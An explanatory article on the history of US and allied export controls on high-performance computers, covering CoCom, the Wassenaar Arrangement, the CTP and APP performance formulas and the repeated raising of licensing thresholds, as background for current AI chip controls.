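# How US export limits on fast computers were overtaken by ordinary hardware, and what that suggests about AI chip controls

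## What were the computer export controls, and how did they work during the Cold War?

An export control is a rule that bars a company from selling a product abroad, or from selling it to certain buyers, without a government license. From the late 1940s the United States and its allies applied such rules to computers, chiefly to keep fast machines out of the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and China. The United States kept applying them, to a wider set of countries, after the Cold War ended. From the early 1990s a computer's theoretical speed determined whether it fell under the strictest rules. As ordinary commercial hardware kept reaching the threshold, Washington raised it from 195 million theoretical operations per second at the start of the decade to 190,000 million in 2002, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*. Today the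 United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and think tanks in both countries have drawn parallels with the Cold War rules, according to Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*.

Computers are dual-use goods, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. The same mainframe that schedules freight trains can, with different software, run calculations for a missile bureau. Licensing officials therefore had to assess the machine, who would own it (the end user), what the owner would do with it (the end use), and whether someone might later move or reprogram it. Governments built much of their system for controlling computer sales in response to that last risk.

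### The military reasons

American officials repeatedly cited nuclear weapons design, codebreaking and anti-submarine warfare as reasons for restricting the fastest computers. A secret memorandum among the papers of the State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985) named weapons design and submarine hunting, and added the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile-defense program. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) records that President George H. W. Bush gave Congress a similar list in 1992, which included codebreaking. The study, sponsored by the US Commerce and Defense Departments, is one of the main sources on how the computer controls developed.

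Nuclear weapons designers use computers to simulate what happens inside a device, so that they can try out variations without exploding each one. But a country can design a bomb without a computer. McLoughlin and Fergusson point out that American scientists designed the first atomic weapons with slide rules. A useful simulation also needs data and software that come partly from real tests. Computing power is therefore most useful to a country that has already tested weapons and wants smaller or more efficient ones, or wants to run fewer tests and hide its progress.

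Codebreaking and submarine hunting both require fast results. A codebreaker who tries possible keys one after another will eventually find the right one, but by then the intercepted message may be worthless. Goodman and colleagues give the example of an agency that needs each key within 24 hours. In anti-submarine warfare, analysts try to find a vessel's faint trace in a mass of sensor readings, and they need the result in minutes or seconds, before the submarine has moved on. For both tasks, a faster computer can make the difference between a usable answer and none, which helps explain why officials paid so much attention to speed.

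American agencies were doing this work themselves on commercial machines. Time reported that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency used the Cyber 74, a Control Data Corporation mainframe, to interpret satellite data, decipher intercepted codes and analyze tracking reports on Soviet submarines. Control Data also wanted to sell computers from the same family to the Soviet Union.

### How CoCom worked

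No single country could keep computers from the Soviet bloc if its allies were willing to sell them. In November 1949, the United States and several West European governments agreed on the framework for the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, which began work in Paris on January 1, 1950. The first members were the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. West Germany, Canada and others joined within months, Japan joined in 1953, and CoCom eventually had 17 members. Sweden and Switzerland, which also made some of the controlled goods, did not join but cooperated informally.

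CoCom was not based on a treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment (1979), a research office of the US Congress, called it a "gentlemen's agreement" in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* and doubted that the founders had ever put it in writing. In the early years, American aid held it together. US aid to Western Europe came to almost $6.3 billion in 1949, while trade between Western and Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion. A later American law threatened to cut off aid to any country that shipped embargoed goods. The Office found that this leverage was gone by the 1970s, but the members stayed anyway. West German officials said that CoCom would probably collapse if anyone tried to make it formal.

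CoCom's members kept three common lists, covering munitions, nuclear materials and equipment, and industrial goods. They seldom argued over the first two. The industrial list covered dual-use goods, including jet engines, air traffic control equipment and computers, and had three levels of control. Members could not sell goods on the strictest level, International List I, to a communist country unless CoCom granted an exception. They could sell List II goods up to a fixed quantity, and List III goods if they monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale to the committee. Members reviewed the lists every few years, and by the late 1970s most changes just updated the technical descriptions.

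Each government then wrote the lists into its own law and issued its own licenses. CoCom had no inspectors, courts or fines, so only a firm's home government could punish it for breaking the rules. In the United States, the Commerce Department handled license applications under a series of Export Administration Acts. The American list was longer and stricter than CoCom's.

The exceptions procedure took up much of the committee's time. If a firm in a member country wanted to sell a List I computer to a factory in Poland, it applied to its own government, which could forward the request to Paris. National representatives met there once a week, and the other governments studied the case at home. American reviewers looked at the machine's technical specifications, the buyer, the stated purpose and foreign availability, meaning whether the factory could get something comparable from a supplier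 outside CoCom. The rules called for an answer in 18 days, with an automatic extension of two weeks and further weeks if the requesting government allowed them. Approval had to be unanimous, so one objection could stop the sale.

In practice, CoCom's members approved nearly every request for an exception. They rejected 31 of the 1,087 requests they considered in 1977, and the United States had objected to 30 of those 31. American firms were among the heaviest users of the procedure because they led the world in computers and so had the most to sell that needed an exception. The value of computer sales approved this way rose from $21 million in 1971 to $168 million in 1977. From 1973 onward, computers made up at least half the value of all approved exceptions, excluding a few very large deals that never went through.

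A government could also defy the committee by declaring a "national interest exception" and allowing a sale despite an objection. Members did this about a dozen times in CoCom's first 30 years. The veto rested only on custom among allies who expected to meet again the following week.

American law went further than CoCom's rules. The Commerce Department claimed authority over American goods after they left the country, so a French company needed a new US license before reselling an American computer in Eastern Europe. Galeev and Sastry note that no other CoCom member imposed such re-export controls, and the allies resented them. French officials complained that the US government could delay a French sale while American firms pursued the same customer.

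### Sales and refusals

US controls on computer exports depended a good deal on relations with Moscow and Beijing, and they loosened during the détente of the 1970s. A presidential directive, National Security Decision Memorandum 247, set the US position ahead of CoCom's 1974 review of its computer list. The Intelligence Community Staff's *Soviet Clandestine Collection of Embargoed Technology* (1976) includes its text. The directive raised the speed limit for a simplified procedure from 8 million to 32 million bits per second, measured by "processing data rate". Below that limit, CoCom would approve a sale automatically after 28 days if the buyer signed a statement of peaceful use and gave the seller access to the computer room. The seller's staff would then visit every month, or every quarter for slower machines, and report their findings. Above the limit, officials would decide case by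 case and allow only "demonstrably peaceful applications". The 1974 rules thus already included a numerical limit on speed, alongside separate figures for memory, tape drives and communication lines.

Under President Ford, Control Data received permission to sell several Cyber 17x systems to the Soviet oil and gas industries. The US government also approved other computers for Soviet air traffic control and for the Kama River truck plant. The 1974 directive required officials to treat China exactly like the Soviet Union, but in October 1976 Ford's White House approved a Control Data sale to China while acknowledging that its terms did not meet that requirement or the usual safeguards. The Secretary of State had judged that the sale served US foreign policy interests, and the Secretary of Defense had concluded that, under special conditions, it would not add significantly to China's military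 potential.

President Carter refused to let the Soviet Union buy a bigger machine, the $13 million Cyber 76, which it had spent three years trying to get for a UN-sponsored weather-forecasting system. Control Data offered to have its own technicians run the computer and to program it to raise an alarm if anyone tried to change its task. Carter at first favored the sale, but Defense Department scientists grew alarmed, given what the earlier Cyber 74 was doing for American intelligence, and the Commerce Department denied the license.

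In July 1978, President Carter cancelled the sale of a $6.8 million Sperry Rand computer to Tass, the Soviet news agency, because Soviet courts had sentenced several dissidents, not because of what the machine could do. A senior American official quoted in Time's *Is trade a good weapon?* asked whether Moscow would really free dissidents "over a computer that they could buy from the French". Carter reversed the decision the following April, but a French firm eventually got the contract. West German officials told Congress's researchers that they found the episode bewildering.

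The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended most of the remaining leniency. Carter reported in a letter to Congress that on January 11, 1980, the Secretary of Commerce had denied eight applications to export high-technology goods to the Soviet Union on national security grounds, and that existing licenses were under review. The Carter and Reagan administrations then canceled several sales of high-end computers. Washington had become far less willing to believe what Soviet buyers said they would use the equipment for, although the equipment was no more dangerous than it had been in the Ford years.

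### Personal computers and the first retreat

All of these procedures were designed for large machines with known owners. An official could review the sale of one mainframe to a gas ministry, and a Control Data engineer could check each month whether it was still there. The procedures did not suit personal computers. Apple introduced the first commercially successful one in 1977, and IBM followed four years later. Soon manufacturers in many countries were making millions of machines small enough for a traveler to carry across a border, and selling them through more shops and dealers than any government could track.

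Until the mid-1980s, the United States required approval to export nearly any computer to a communist country. In January 1985, the Commerce Department removed the license requirement for the cheapest class, the first wave of personal computers, which included the IBM PC-XT. Goodman and colleagues present this as an acknowledgment that officials could not in practice stop such machines from spreading, whatever their value to an adversary. Further liberalization came only in August 1988, when Congress passed the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act.

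From then on, policymakers gradually relaxed the rules for mass-market computers. They had already begun to build a stricter system for the few very fast machines, which cost tens of millions of dollars each.

### The 1984 arrangement with Japan

The American company Cray Research introduced the first modern supercomputers in the mid-1970s, and for some years only American firms made such machines. Japanese firms caught up in the early 1980s. An American license requirement would do little if buyers could get similar machines from Japan, then the only other producer, so on March 16, 1984 a committee of senior US officials decided to seek an agreement with Japan on export controls. The two governments reached one that year and kept it out of public view. In August 1985, by which time the regime included West Germany, a State Department memorandum still described its existence as classified.

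The arrangement covered more countries than CoCom, which restricted sales to communist countries. The two supercomputer producers also coordinated their sales to other countries, because a Soviet scientist could otherwise use a supercomputer in a friendly or neutral one. Every export contract therefore included a clause denying access to citizens of the countries under CoCom embargo, including China.

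For the first seven years, American and Japanese officials kept a list of the ten or so fastest computer models and coordinated each export of a machine on it. A new model joined the list once it exceeded 100 megaflops (Mflops), or 100 million floating-point operations per second, the kind of arithmetic that scientific programs use for very large and very small numbers. This threshold was not high even at the time, since the Cray-1, a 1970s design, had a theoretical peak of 160 Mflops. But so few such machines existed that officials could keep track of each one. The State Department counted 109 supercomputers of American origin worldwide, excluding those of the Defense Department, with 65 of them in the United States.

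A buyer outside the supplier countries also had to accept safeguards, conditions on how the machine was run after delivery. These could include:

- guards or other surveillance around the clock;
- audit software that recorded what the computer did, so that inspectors could review the records for unauthorized work;
- limits on which people could enter the room or use the system.

By 1992 the rules had five levels of strictness, depending on the buyer's country. The United States and Japan imposed nothing on each other and little on close allies such as Britain and France. Sales to South Korea and Sweden required a written safeguards plan. Sales to other countries also required a certificate from the buyer's government, and an application from a country such as Iran would generally fail whatever the buyer promised.

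Washington had trouble applying the same standard at home. In the 1985 papers, officials worried that scientists from embargoed countries had already spent hundreds of hours on supercomputers inside the United States, while Japan had turned down three dozen visa applications to enforce its part of the agreement. At a meeting on August 12, 1985, most agencies favored a strict ban on access to government-owned machines. The Energy Department and the White House science office asked for more time, saying that nobody had properly explained the threat to them. The group put off a decision on university machines until it had consulted the academics. The National Science Foundation, which was paying for four new university supercomputer centers, accepted most of the proposed security measures but objected to guarding every remote terminal users might log in from, because there were too many.

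American manufacturers disliked the arrangement for other reasons. Until 1988 the government published no rules, and a working group under the Commerce Department decided informally, sale by sale, what counted as a supercomputer and which safeguards applied. The decisions looked arbitrary to the companies. They also suspected that Japan was more lenient with its own firms. According to Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, those firms could sell in markets that the US government had closed to Americans. In the 1988 trade act, Congress required the government to publish a definition, and the Commerce Department proposed one that December, setting the threshold at 160 Mflops, the speed of the Cray-1. In June 1991, after several months of talks, the two governments dropped the list of names and adopted a general threshold of 195 MTOPS (millions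 of theoretical operations per second), a new unit. The White House announced that the two countries would consult before every supercomputer export to a country of security or proliferation concern (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1991).

### From CoCom to Wassenaar

By then CoCom was losing its purpose. In May 1991 its members agreed to lift controls on goods that were widely available outside the group. Tech Monitor reported that the new policy halved the core list of civilian technologies, which had been cut by a third a year earlier, and opened the Soviet market to Western personal computers, minicomputers and workstations. The Soviet Union broke up at the end of that year. The members could not agree on which countries the controls should now cover, and they closed CoCom in 1994.

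In July 1996, two years after CoCom ended, a larger group of governments completed its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement. It covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods, including computers. Like CoCom, it keeps common control lists, but it names no target countries. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, count 42 participating states, including Russia and other former members of the Soviet bloc. China has never joined. Krige and Daniels (2023), in *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy*, argue that the arrangement has very little power over what each government sells because the members' politics differ so much.

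The largest change was that members lost their veto over one another's exports. Each Wassenaar member decides on its own exports under its own law, and the others cannot block or review the decision. Members report their transfers of dual-use goods twice a year, and for the more sensitive items they notify the group within 60 days of refusing a license. The arrangement does not forbid an "undercut", in which one country makes a sale that another has just refused. If the United States denies a license for a computer, a firm in another member state may sell a similar machine to the same buyer with its own government's approval, and under the arrangement the United States can only raise the matter in consultations.

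## How was a computer's speed turned into a legal number?

A government can limit exports by speed only if companies and officials agree on how to measure it. While the arrangement with Japan relied on a list of named models, they hardly needed a common measure. When the Commerce Department proposed a 160 Mflops threshold in 1988, it therefore included a standard formula for rating a machine. Manufacturers thought the limit was too low. In January 1990 the department promised to review the limit every year and proposed replacing it with three, at 100, 150 and 300 Mflops, depending mainly on the buyer's country.

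Neither version took effect. In June 1990 CoCom adopted a new measure, Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), and a year later the United States and Japan used it to set their 195 MTOPS threshold. Goodman and colleagues describe one MTOPS as roughly equivalent to one Mflops. But CTP also gave credit for whole-number arithmetic, adjusted for the length of the numbers. It worked for slow machines as well as fast ones, which CoCom needed because its list also covered ordinary computers.

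To work as law, the rating also had to be easy to complete, independent of software and open to government audit, and it had to produce a single number for each computer. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, listed these requirements in *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), which it wrote for exporters. An exporter had to calculate the rating from the machine's design, before anyone knew which programs the customer would run or how well they would run.

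### Calculating CTP

The technical note in the Export Administration Regulations' *Category 4* divides a computer into "computing elements", typically arithmetic units. One chip can contain several of them. The exporter begins with the rate R at which each element works, in millions of operations per second. If one floating-point operation takes t microseconds, then

R = 1/t

using addition or multiplication, whichever is faster. For an element that handles only whole numbers, R = 1/(3t), so its additions count for a third as much.

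The exporter then adjusts for word length (WL), the number of bits in each number that the element processes:

L = 1/3 + WL/96

L is 1 for 64-bit numbers, 2/3 for 32-bit numbers, and 1/2 for 16-bit numbers. Multiplying R by L gives the element's theoretical performance, TP.

Finally, the exporter ranks the elements from fastest to slowest and adds them up:

CTP = TP₁ + C₂TP₂ + C₃TP₃ + … + CₙTPₙ

The fastest element's speed counts in full. The speed of each other element is multiplied by a coefficient C, which depends on how closely the elements are connected. If they share memory, C is 0.75. If they have separate memories and exchange data over special channels, C starts at 0.75 and falls in stages to 0.30 for elements beyond the 256th.

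Take an imaginary processor that runs at 500 megahertz and completes one 64-bit floating-point addition and one 64-bit multiplication in every cycle. Each operation takes 0.002 microseconds, so R is 500, L is 1 and TP is 500. Under the technical note, units that perform different operations in the same cycle are separate elements, so this processor has two:

CTP = 500 + (0.75 × 500) = 875 MTOPS

Now put 32 of these processors in one machine with shared memory. It has 64 elements, of which one counts in full and 63 count at three-quarters:

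CTP = 500 + (63 × 0.75 × 500) = 24,125 MTOPS

That is about 14 percent less than 32 times the rating of one processor.

### The Itanium server

A Commerce Department rule in the Federal Register (2002) set the last and highest MTOPS limit, 190,000, for the group of countries that included China and Russia. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that Intel's Itanium chip prompted the change. One Itanium rated 6,500 MTOPS, and a popular server with 32 of them rated 190,000.

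At first sight, these two figures do not fit the formula. The server comes to 157,625 MTOPS if the first chip counts in full and the other 31 at three-quarters, or 208,000 if all 32 count in full. The official figure lies between these totals.

The mismatch arises because the discount applies to elements, not to chips. The 6,500 MTOPS for one Itanium already includes a discount on every element except the chip's fastest. When 32 chips work together, those elements do not lose anything more. The only change is that 31 of the 32 fastest elements now count at three-quarters too. The server's rating is therefore

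CTP = 208,000 − (31 × 0.25 × TP₁)

where TP₁ is the rating of the fastest element on each chip. This gives 190,000 if TP₁ is about 2,300 MTOPS, or roughly a third of the chip's total. Both published ratings are round numbers, so 2,300 is only an estimate.

Another pair of ratings fits the same explanation. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, mentions a forthcoming chip rated at 6,100 MTOPS and a four-chip computer rated at about 24,000. Applying the discount to three whole chips would give the computer a rating of 19,825, well below the official figure.

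According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's guide, exporters could not do some CTP calculations correctly without the manufacturer's proprietary details about the chip. Even experts who had those details found it hard to agree on the correct value.

### What the rating left out

CTP described how fast a computer could run if every arithmetic unit were busy in every cycle. Real programs rarely keep every unit busy, and GAO listed several reasons for this that the formula did not capture.

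A computer's useful speed also depends on its memory and its internal bus, the set of wires that carries data between its parts. A processor cannot multiply two numbers until they arrive from memory, and if fetching them takes longer than multiplying them, the arithmetic unit sits idle. A slow or narrow bus also delays the data. Two machines with identical processors can therefore differ a good deal in useful speed and still have the same CTP.

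The formula's coefficients made only a crude allowance for the connections between processors, so GAO slightly overstated the problem when it also listed them as an omission. For elements with separate memories, the formula reduced the coefficient only if the connecting channels carried less than 20 megabytes per second, and a channel ten times faster than that did not raise the coefficient. For the second to twelfth elements, the formula ignored channel speed altogether if each element was rated above 50 MTOPS, as any serious processor soon was.

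Speed also depends on software. The Bureau's guide notes that a better compiler (the program that translates a programmer's code into machine instructions) and careful tuning can double the speed of some applications. The designers of CTP deliberately left software out because a customer could change it after the sale.

In December 1997 the Defense Department brought together officials, computer companies and academics to judge how much this mattered. They found that delivered systems' performance could differ from the MTOPS rating by up to a factor of two because manufacturers used such varied designs, and they expected larger gaps in the near future. But they concluded that MTOPS still worked for a single computing element and needed only modest refinements for machines with many. They recommended a review every two years of whatever measure the government used.

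An error of that size mattered to a company whose product was close to the threshold, but it does not explain why the threshold kept rising. Between 1991 and 2002 it rose almost a thousandfold, doubling about every 13 months. An accurate measure would have kept the controls useful for roughly one more year.

A more serious defect was that the formula overrated ordinary processors relative to the computers that most worried officials. Those were vector supercomputers, such as Cray's, which apply a single instruction to a whole row of numbers. They were expensive, and few companies made them. Ordinary "scalar" processors handle numbers one at a time, but during the 1990s their makers added multimedia extensions, circuits that process several short numbers at once for sound and pictures. These circuits did little for the long, precise calculations in a weapons simulation, but exporters had to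 count them in the CTP. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), this overstated the scientific computing power of such systems by as much as a factor of two.

The Bureau concluded that by the early 2000s CTP was putting cheap, widely available systems on a level with specially ordered supercomputers of much greater military value. An example shows how the formula could do this. Suppose a unit adds eight 8-bit whole numbers in each cycle. The penalty for whole numbers reduces the eight additions to 8/3, and multiplying by the word-length adjustment for 8 bits, about 0.42, gives about 1.1 operations per cycle. That is a higher score than a unit gets for completing one 64-bit floating-point multiplication per cycle, although only the floating-point unit is much use to a physicist.

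### The calls to drop MTOPS

Three reports published within five months of each other recommended getting rid of the measure. The first, from GAO, came in December 2000. Its auditors had found that government experts and computer companies considered MTOPS outdated and invalid because processor designs had changed and buyers could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster. GAO asked the Commerce Department to convene a panel of experts. The department replied that this was unnecessary because the administration was already studying the matter, but it gave the auditors no evidence of a study as broad as the one they wanted.

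McLoughlin and Fergusson summarize the other two. In February 2001 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended relying on existing controls on software, which it considered a more workable way than MTOPS to limit what countries such as China could do. In April the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, went furthest, arguing that the government should abolish both MTOPS and the export controls on computers. It reasoned that a fast computer was often no longer one machine, so no single parameter could measure a modern system's performance. President Clinton had taken a similar position in January, shortly before leaving office, but a law passed in November 1997 required the executive branch to keep the controls.

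Finding a replacement was harder than criticizing MTOPS. A Commerce Department advisory committee, with members from industry and government, had examined three:

- **Counting processors.** The government might require a license for any computer with eight or more, for example. The rule would not need changing each time chips became faster, but specialists could not agree on what counted as one processor.
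- **Power dissipation.** Japan used a ratio of watts per MTOPS to the size of the computer's case to assess environmental effects. The committee rejected it because two equally fast computers would get different results if their cases were different sizes.
- **A benchmark.** Linpack, a standard test program, measures speed on a real calculation. But the result depends on the operating system, which an exporter may not know, and companies could design machines to get around the test.

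GAO also collected ideas from the national laboratories and elsewhere. Sandia National Laboratory suggested tying the limit to chips that had gone into mass production in the previous six months. Others wanted to control only machines fast enough for the Top500, a public list of the world's most powerful computers. Either rule would have raised the limit automatically with the market. One official objected that the Sandia plan had no basis in national security, since sales figures do not show what an adversary could do with a computer.

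According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, defenders of MTOPS argued that it gave companies and officials a common classification for every type of computer, that the government could raise the limit as technology advanced, and that an imperfect benchmark was better than none. They did not claim that it was accurate. Their case is partly supported by the fact that most of the proposed alternatives failed because they were hard to define, easy to evade or dependent on facts that the exporter did not have. A peak rate avoids most of these problems because it is calculated from the design, but this also means that it cannot show how the machine will perform in use. The defenders' argument holds only if some control is worth having. CSIS thought that none was, and a better measure could not answer that objection.

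### Weighted teraflops

In 2004 the Commerce Department finally convened its panel, which agreed to replace MTOPS. The advisory committee developed a new formula, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). The United States and Japan proposed it to the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2005, and the members accepted it unanimously that December. It entered US rules on April 24, 2006.

APP is much simpler than CTP. For each processor, the exporter takes the number of floating-point additions and multiplications it completes per cycle, counting only those on numbers of 64 bits or more, and divides by the cycle time. This gives a rate R in trillions of operations per second, or teraflops. The exporter multiplies each rate by a weight W and adds the results:

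APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

The weight W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other kind, and the result is measured in weighted teraflops (WT). Short-word operations are not counted, and each additional processor counts in full. A vector processor must have at least two vector units and eight vector registers (small, fast stores inside the processor), each holding at least 64 numbers. The multimedia extensions in ordinary chips of the time fell well short of these requirements.

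The Bureau's guide gives worked examples for several machines. One ordinary processor, a 2.6-gigahertz AMD Opteron, completes two operations per cycle. Its peak is therefore 0.0052 teraflops, and its APP is 0.3 × 0.0052 = 0.00156 WT.

| Machine | Processors counted | Peak teraflops | Weight | APP (WT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opteron servers linked by Ethernet, any number | 4 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.006 |
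| Cray XT3 (Opterons on Cray's own network) | 1,024 | 5.3 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Cray X1E (vector processors) | 16 | 0.29 | 0.9 | 0.26 |
| Cray X1E (vector processors) | 1,024 | 18.4 | 0.9 | 16.6 |

The new limit was 0.75 WT. A computer built from ordinary processors could reach a peak of 2.5 teraflops before its maker needed a license to sell it to China, while a vector machine reached the limit at about 0.83 teraflops. The weights favored companies that sold ordinary processors and concentrated the controls on the few that made vector machines. The first row of the table shows another concession, carried over from CTP. If standard networking equipment connected the servers, the exporter counted only the fastest one.

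The Bureau justified the weights with measurements showing that, on applications that mattered to the government, vector machines came much closer to their theoretical peak than other machines did. The 0.3 weight was a "rough approximation" of the difference. APP thus corrected for memory and connections only on average, by class of machine. Within each class it ignored differences in them, as CTP had, and it still took no account of software. The government had considered formulas that included memory or connection speed, but they raised problems of definition or required even more proprietary data.

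The two measures counted different things, so the Bureau had no fixed rate for converting one into the other. For some of the lesser limits in its rules, it looked for a chip whose CTP matched the old limit, calculated its APP and rounded up. The lowest limit, 6 MTOPS, was close to the rating of Intel's 386, a 1980s chip, and became 0.00001 WT.

The main limit of 0.75 WT took more judgment. Officials considered the government's own benchmark tests and purchases, and the Chinese clusters on the Top500 list. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) accepted that they had collected a lot of data, but its auditors could not find out why the data had led to 0.75 rather than another figure, because nobody had recorded the steps. The auditors also pointed out that owners of the listed machines reported their own results. Commerce replied that the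 list's organizers checked entries at random and that Defense Department tests on comparable systems had given consistent results. Under the new limit, 28 of the 29 computers that Commerce had licensed under extensive conditions since 2002 would no longer need a license.

APP is still in use. AMD (2026) publishes the weighted teraflops of its server chips for exporters. The US rules on AI chips, however, use a different measure, total processing performance, which also adjusts for word length.

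## How far was the threshold raised, and who pushed for it?

Whichever formula the government used, officials still had to choose a number, and between 1993 and 2002 they announced a new one seven times. McLoughlin and Fergusson give the fullest list of dates, and GAO's reviews of the changes fill some of the gaps. For China, Russia and similar countries, the levels were:

| Announced | In force | Level (MTOPS) | Ordinary hardware at the time |
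|---|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 1992 | 195 | PCs with Intel's 486 chip, about 12.5 |
| September 1993 | February 1994 | 1,500 | New Pentium and Alpha machines, about 200 |
| October 1995 | January 1996 | 2,000 military, 7,000 civilian | Machines of 4,000 to 5,000, which officials already thought beyond control |
| July 1999 | July 1999 (civilian), February 2000 (military) | 6,500 military, 12,300 civilian | Pentium III, about 1,300; chips above 5,000 expected in 2000 |
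| February 2000 | By mid-August 2000 | 20,000 civilian | Faster mass-market chips, expected within six months |
| August 2000 | At once | 28,000 for all buyers | Eight-processor computers of 26,000, expected in early 2001 |
| January 2001 | February 2001 | 85,000 | Pentium III, up to about 2,630 |
| January 2002 | March 2002 | 190,000 | 32-processor Itanium servers, expected in early 2002 |

The first two figures are the levels at which the government treated a machine as a supercomputer and applied special safeguards, though many slower machines still needed an ordinary license. From 1996 onward, the figures are the levels above which a sale to China or Russia needed a license.

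The 13-month doubling time is an average over the 127 months from June 1991 to January 2002, when the threshold rose by a factor of about 974, or 9.9 doublings. GAO counts from 1993 and describes a nearly thousandfold rise in eight years, which would mean a doubling time of less than ten months.

The civilian threshold rose unevenly. It increased 36-fold between 1991 and the start of 1996, by only 75% over the next three and a half years, and then 15-fold in the following 30 months.

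Faster chips explain only part of the increase. In 1993 a machine with one of the newest chips could reach about 200 MTOPS, roughly the supercomputer threshold at the time. The Itanium of 2002 was rated at 6,500 MTOPS, about 32 times as much, but the threshold had risen 974-fold. The rest of the increase came from the number of chips in each machine, since by 2002 officials were basing the limit on servers with 32 chips.

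### The 1993 decision

When President Clinton took office in January 1993, a computer rated above 12.5 MTOPS, the speed of a common office PC, generally needed an export license. A Washington Monthly article by the editor of a trade newsletter, who sided firmly with the industry, reports that more than a third of the $30 billion in overseas computer sales in 1992 required licenses. Manufacturers complained that the reviews delayed shipments by months and made them look unreliable. In one case, the Defense Department would not clear computers for a Brazilian chocolate factory until the seller gave assurances that nobody would divert them to nuclear weapons work.

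By the summer of 1993, computer makers were preparing to mass-produce machines with Intel's first Pentium and Digital Equipment's Alpha chip. The licensing agencies responded in August by raising the limit for ordinary computers to 67 MTOPS, about a third of what the new machines could do, and then discussed raising it to 110. Clinton had promised Silicon Valley during his campaign to ease the licensing burden. In September, as part of a broader strategy to promote exports, the White House announced a limit of 500 MTOPS for ordinary computers and 2,000 for supercomputers.

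Critics thought the decision would help weapons programs. Kenneth Timmerman, who had criticized earlier American sales to Iraq, called it "an open invitation to proliferators everywhere." Many mid-level Pentagon officials had spent their careers resisting such changes, but William Perry, who became Defense Secretary, favored them. William Reinsch, the Commerce Department's under secretary for exports, later summed up the administration's reasoning: "The Pentagon needs [the high-tech industry] more than they need the Pentagon." On this view, the military would increasingly depend on commercial technology, and manufacturers needed foreign sales to pay for the next generation of it.

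Japan, the closest partner of the United States in supercomputer controls, also objected. The two governments were supposed to coordinate these controls, but McLoughlin and Fergusson report that the United States moved to 2,000 MTOPS on its own. Japan protested and raised its own limit only to 1,500, the same figure as in the American rule of February 1994. This reversed the pattern in CoCom, where the United States had usually been the member that objected to other countries' sales.

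### Four tiers of countries

On October 5, 1995, Clinton announced a more thorough reform, which drew on the study by Goodman and colleagues and took effect on January 25, 1996. It sorted countries into four tiers based on their records on weapons proliferation, their relations with the United States and the risk that someone there would pass a computer on.

The export rules for a computer depended on the buyer's tier. Suppose an American company had a 5,000 MTOPS machine to sell in 1996. It could ship the machine without a license to France, in tier 1, or to Brazil, then in tier 2, where licensing began at 10,000 MTOPS. China was in tier 3, along with Russia, India, Israel and 46 other countries. A Chinese bank could buy the machine without a license because the civilian limit was 7,000, but a sale to a Chinese military laboratory needed one because the military limit was 2,000. Iran was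 in tier 4, and the US government would almost certainly have refused the sale.

A seller who met the conditions used a "license exception", a standing permission that required no application. The seller therefore had to decide whether a tier 3 buyer was civilian or military. This saved the government much work, but many Chinese state-owned companies had close ties to the armed forces, and a salesman in California or Hong Kong was not well placed to investigate them.

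### Congress reverses part of the reform

Within two years, reports emerged that Russian and Chinese military research centers, including nuclear weapons laboratories, had obtained American high-performance computers. Congress responded by adding new rules to the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1998. Clinton had twice threatened a veto but signed the act on November 18, 1997, according to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened*.

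The act left the tiers and the 7,000 MTOPS civilian limit in place, but it took the final judgment about buyers away from the seller. A company that wanted to ship a computer of more than 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country now had to notify the Commerce Department first. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Exports of High Performance Computers Under License Exception CTP* (1998) sets out the procedure:

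1. The exporter filled in the same form as for a license application and marked it as a notice.
2. Within 24 hours of registering the notice, Commerce sent it to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.
3. If any of them objected in writing within the ten-day period, the notice became a license application. Officials could not stop the clock to ask questions, as they could with an ordinary application.
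4. If nobody objected, the exporter could ship on the eleventh day, after confirming this with Commerce.
5. Within 30 days of the export, the company reported the buyer's name and address, the carrier and the machine's model or serial number.

The bureau estimated that a notice would take 52.5 minutes to prepare and a report 15 minutes, so the paperwork was fairly light. But a seller could no longer promise a customer that a sale would go through.

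Commerce also had to verify each of these computers after delivery. Reinsch told Congress that the new requirements were "unrealistic both philosophically and procedurally", and that they would waste scarce inspectors and help foreign competitors. He was at least partly right about the inspectors. In January 2002 a Commerce official testified that more than 700 checks were outstanding in China, where the government dictated the schedule. The official said some of the computers still waiting to be checked were no longer fast enough to be covered by the export controls.

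The act's other main provision let the President raise the 2,000 MTOPS notification threshold only after sending Congress a report and waiting 180 days. The report had to cover whether other countries could supply computers between the old and new thresholds, all the militarily significant uses of such computers, and what those uses would mean for American security. The text in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*, a page on a legal research site, also shows that Congress prohibited moving some countries out of tier 3. The ban covered nuclear-weapon states outside NATO (Russia and China). It also covered countries that had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty but whose ratification the nuclear test ban treaty needed (India, Pakistan and Israel).

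Clinton had already signed the act when the House created the Cox Committee in 1998 to investigate the transfer of American technology to China. The committee published its report in May 1999. McLoughlin and Fergusson are therefore wrong to write that Congress passed the act partly in response to the committee.

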